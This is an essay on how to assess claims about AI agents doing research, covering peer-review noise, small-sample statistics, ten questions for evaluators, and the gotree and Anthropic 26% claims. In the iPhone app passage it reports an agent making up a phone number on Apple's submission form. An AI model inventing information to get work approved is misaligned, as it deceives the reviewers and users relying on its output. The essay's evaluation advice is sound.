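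*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can either overstate or understate what an agent can do. Companies can train agents on any task precise enough for a program to grade, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. A low score may only mean that the agent ran out of budget or met a web form that blocks bots.

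### How noisy acceptance is

The best evidence on peer review comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first, in which the organisers sent about a tenth of the 2014 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

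| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

(The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.)

The last row shows what would happen if each committee accepted papers at random. With an acceptance rate of a, they would disagree on a share

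2a(1 − a)

of papers, which is 35.1% when a is 22.7%. The real committees did better than that, but not hugely. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have failed with the other.

Some of these disagreements were mild. The committees could mark a decision as borderline, and if we count near misses as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two came to opposite decisions. Selection for a talk or special mention is not much more reliable. One committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

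Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They split the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see, b is how generous the reviewer is, and e is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After the organisers corrected for generosity, half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

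Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the committees were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but if they are right, acceptance of an agent's paper mostly shows that it isn't obviously bad.

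Because review decisions are noisy, submitting more papers also raises the chance that at least one is accepted. In 2021, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submitted ten papers of that standard would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance, if the decisions were independent. Agents' papers may be worse than the average rejected paper, in which case the developer would need to submit more of them to have the same chance.

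The growth of machine learning doesn't seem to have made this much worse. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates from public scores that two committees at the ICLR conference would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. This is exploratory work by one independent researcher, and the model probably understates disagreement, since it predicts 21.9% where the 2021 experiment found 26.6% after excluding withdrawn papers.

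### The case for a few deep trials

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations. These are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, that researchers run only a few times and judge by reading the logs closely. People may step in when something unrelated to the test gets in the way. Examples include shadow evaluations, the C compiler and Cursor's browser.

The main argument for this design is that it shows what agents can do under good conditions, which gives some warning of what may soon become common. Running a $20,000 project hundreds of times would be far too expensive.

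In the iPhone app experiment, close reading revealed problems that Apple's approval did not. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed human help five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because it forgot where to find its login details. The logs also showed that when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their rules may have encouraged this, because they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple still approved the app, which also has a sound switch that does nothing.

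A benchmark that recorded only whether the app reached the store would have missed all of this. But we can't infer from one success how often the agent would succeed, and such trials are too few to rank models. They are also hard to repeat, partly because the web keeps changing. A later agent might find an account of the first attempt online.

### What small samples allow

In the shadow evaluations, both of the main runs failed. If an agent succeeds with probability p, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that would still produce such a streak 5% of the time is

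p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two failures this is 78%. The same reasoning gives a lower limit when every trial succeeds.

| Trials | Highest plausible success rate if all fail | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |

(These are one-sided 95% bounds.)

An agent that fails 19 times out of 20 can still produce one successful demonstration, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Two failures are equally weak evidence that agents can't do a task.

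These limits use only the count of successes and failures. Kirgis and colleagues also have the reviewers' scores, 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reasons for them. An agent that wrote acceptable papers 78% of the time probably wouldn't have failed so badly twice. But the formula also treats the two questions as a random sample of AI research, which they weren't, and reading the logs can't correct for that.

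Larger samples leave more doubt than people tend to expect. METR's maintainers reviewed 63 patches from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed the tests. Suppose they had accepted exactly half. The margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 63) = 0.12

or about 12 percentage points either way. If maintainers reviewed 63 patches from each of two models, a gap of up to about 17 points between them could easily be chance. Halving these margins takes four times as many reviews. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because patches that share a reviewer aren't fully independent.

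### Ten questions

1. Who chose the task? Someone who already knows what an agent does well can pick a task that flatters it, and a sceptic can do the opposite.

2. Who graded the result, and what did they see? A reviewer who reads only the paper can't find a fault in the code. People are also poor judges of their own work. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, authors in 2021 typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when only about a quarter got in.

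3. How many attempts did they make? A success means much less if the developer tried 40 times and reported one. Pilots count too. Kirgis and colleagues report five runs, of which two were pilots and one was a repeat with another model.

4. What did people do? Restarting a crashed server leaves the research to the agent, but suggesting a better dataset does not. People also do a lot before a run starts. For the iPhone app, setting up the machine and accounts took about eight hours.

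5. What did it cost? Agents often get further with more money, so a result at $3,000 may not hold at $30. The total can mislead, though. The app cost about $1,000, but the agent spent only $25 on building and submitting it, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

6. Could the model have seen the answer? It may remember a solution from its training data or find one on the web. Unpublished questions avoid this, but only until someone publishes the answer.

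7. Are the code and logs public? Without them, nobody outside can tell whether the agent skipped a step or invented a number.

8. Has an outsider read them? Publishing a log doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. Long runs can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours for 100 million. Reviewers have to search or sample, and they will miss things.

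9. How did people do on the same task? A measured result under the same limits is much better than a guess about how long an engineer would take. Without either, it's hard to say whether a failure reflects the agent or the difficulty of the problem.

10. Who gains from the result? An interest doesn't make a claim false, but it's a good reason to want an outside check. This applies to critics of AI companies as well as to the companies.

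### The gotree result and the 26% figure

These questions have very different answers for two well-known claims, Epoch AI's result that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree toolkit almost perfectly and Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

| Question | gotree | 26% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | Epoch AI and METR | Anthropic, from its own work records |
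| Who graded it? | Exact tests, some of them hidden | Claude |
| How many attempts? | The reported score is the best one | Doesn't apply to a share of work |
| What did people do? | Built the tests and scaffold | Set goals and supervised |
| What did it cost? | $251 | About 30,000 agents running at any time |
| Could the model have seen the answer? | Probably | Not a major concern |
| Are code and logs public? | Scaffold and 22 of 25 programs | Work records are internal |
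| Has an outsider read them? | Outsiders can rerun most tasks | Anthropic plans to embed evaluators |
| How did people do? | An estimate of 2–17 weeks | Not a comparison with people |
| Who gains? | The benchmark's makers | Anthropic |

The grading of the gotree result is credible, and Epoch AI has released enough for others to check the method. METR isn't an independent check because it helped build the benchmark, but neither METR nor Epoch AI sells the model.

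The comparison with people is weaker because nobody timed an engineer. If Epoch AI's estimate is right and a week is 40 hours, the agent, which took 14 hours, was between 6 and 49 times faster than an engineer. The cost advantage is more certain, since $251 for even two weeks of an engineer's work comes to about $3 an hour.

At most, this evidence shows that in 2026 an agent could rebuild a medium-sized open-source program almost exactly, for a few hundred dollars, when it had the documentation, many example tests and a copy of the program to run. This was much cheaper than paying an engineer to do it, and probably much faster. The model may have remembered some of the original code. We can't tell from this result how often such a run succeeds, whether maintainers would accept the code, or how the agent would do without a finished program to copy.

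The 26% figure covers real work on a much larger scale, so it avoids the complaint that benchmarks are artificial. Its weakness is that Anthropic's own model gave the ratings. It isn't obvious whether a high figure benefits Anthropic, since it may impress investors but also adds to worries about AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, quotes the company as saying that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI down.

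It's also easy to mistake the figure for a speed-up. Suppose the work Claude leads took up 26% of all research time, and Claude reduced that time to zero. If nothing else changed, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise. The percentage alone can't tell us.

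At most, the figure shows that, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude could do most of the work on about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, given a high-level prompt and a person supervising. Six months earlier, it could do that for almost none of it. This is good evidence of a large change in how Anthropic's staff work, but it doesn't show that Claude did the work well or chose what to work on.

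A small outside check would be enough to expose a seriously inflated figure. If independent researchers rated a random sample of 100 tasks and also put 26% of them at the "leads" level, their margin of error would be about 9 points. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company will publish its measures regularly. If a newer Claude does the rating each time, part of any trend could come from the change of rater, so each new model should also rate an old set of tasks.

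### What a report should disclose

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations, most of which would apply to any claim of automated research. Researchers should say which ability they are testing and what a success would show. They should record when, why and how people stepped in, study the logs and publish them, and report the cost. They should do trial runs to find faults in the setup, then have a second agent watch for problems during the main run. Such a monitor might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple.

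Almost every earlier evaluation the team surveyed failed to meet at least one of these demands. Disagreements about the C compiler show why the first demand matters. Enthusiasts said that months of expert work had been done in days, and critics said that no expert would be proud of the result. Both were right, and they disagreed because nobody had decided beforehand whether the test was meant to measure endurance or quality.

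Kirgis and colleagues add that researchers should disclose their own views and any disagreements within the team. They think evaluations persuade more people when the people who run them disagree about what they will find.

A report should also give the total number of attempts and a human comparison. Neither is a separate item among the six recommendations, though Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting a success rate for a given budget alongside the best result. If logs must stay private, as with unpublished papers or company secrets, an outside reviewer can read them and state what they saw and what the company withheld.

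The information needed to assess a claim can fit in a few sentences. Suppose a company has built an agent that writes machine-learning papers. It might report that outside researchers chose 12 unpublished questions, that the agent tried each one three times, and that experts accepted five of the 36 papers. Staff restarted two crashed runs but gave no advice about methods. Each run cost $3,000 in computing, and each paper took an expert ten hours to check. A reader could then calculate that each accepted paper required, on average, $21,600 of computing and 72 hours of expert time.
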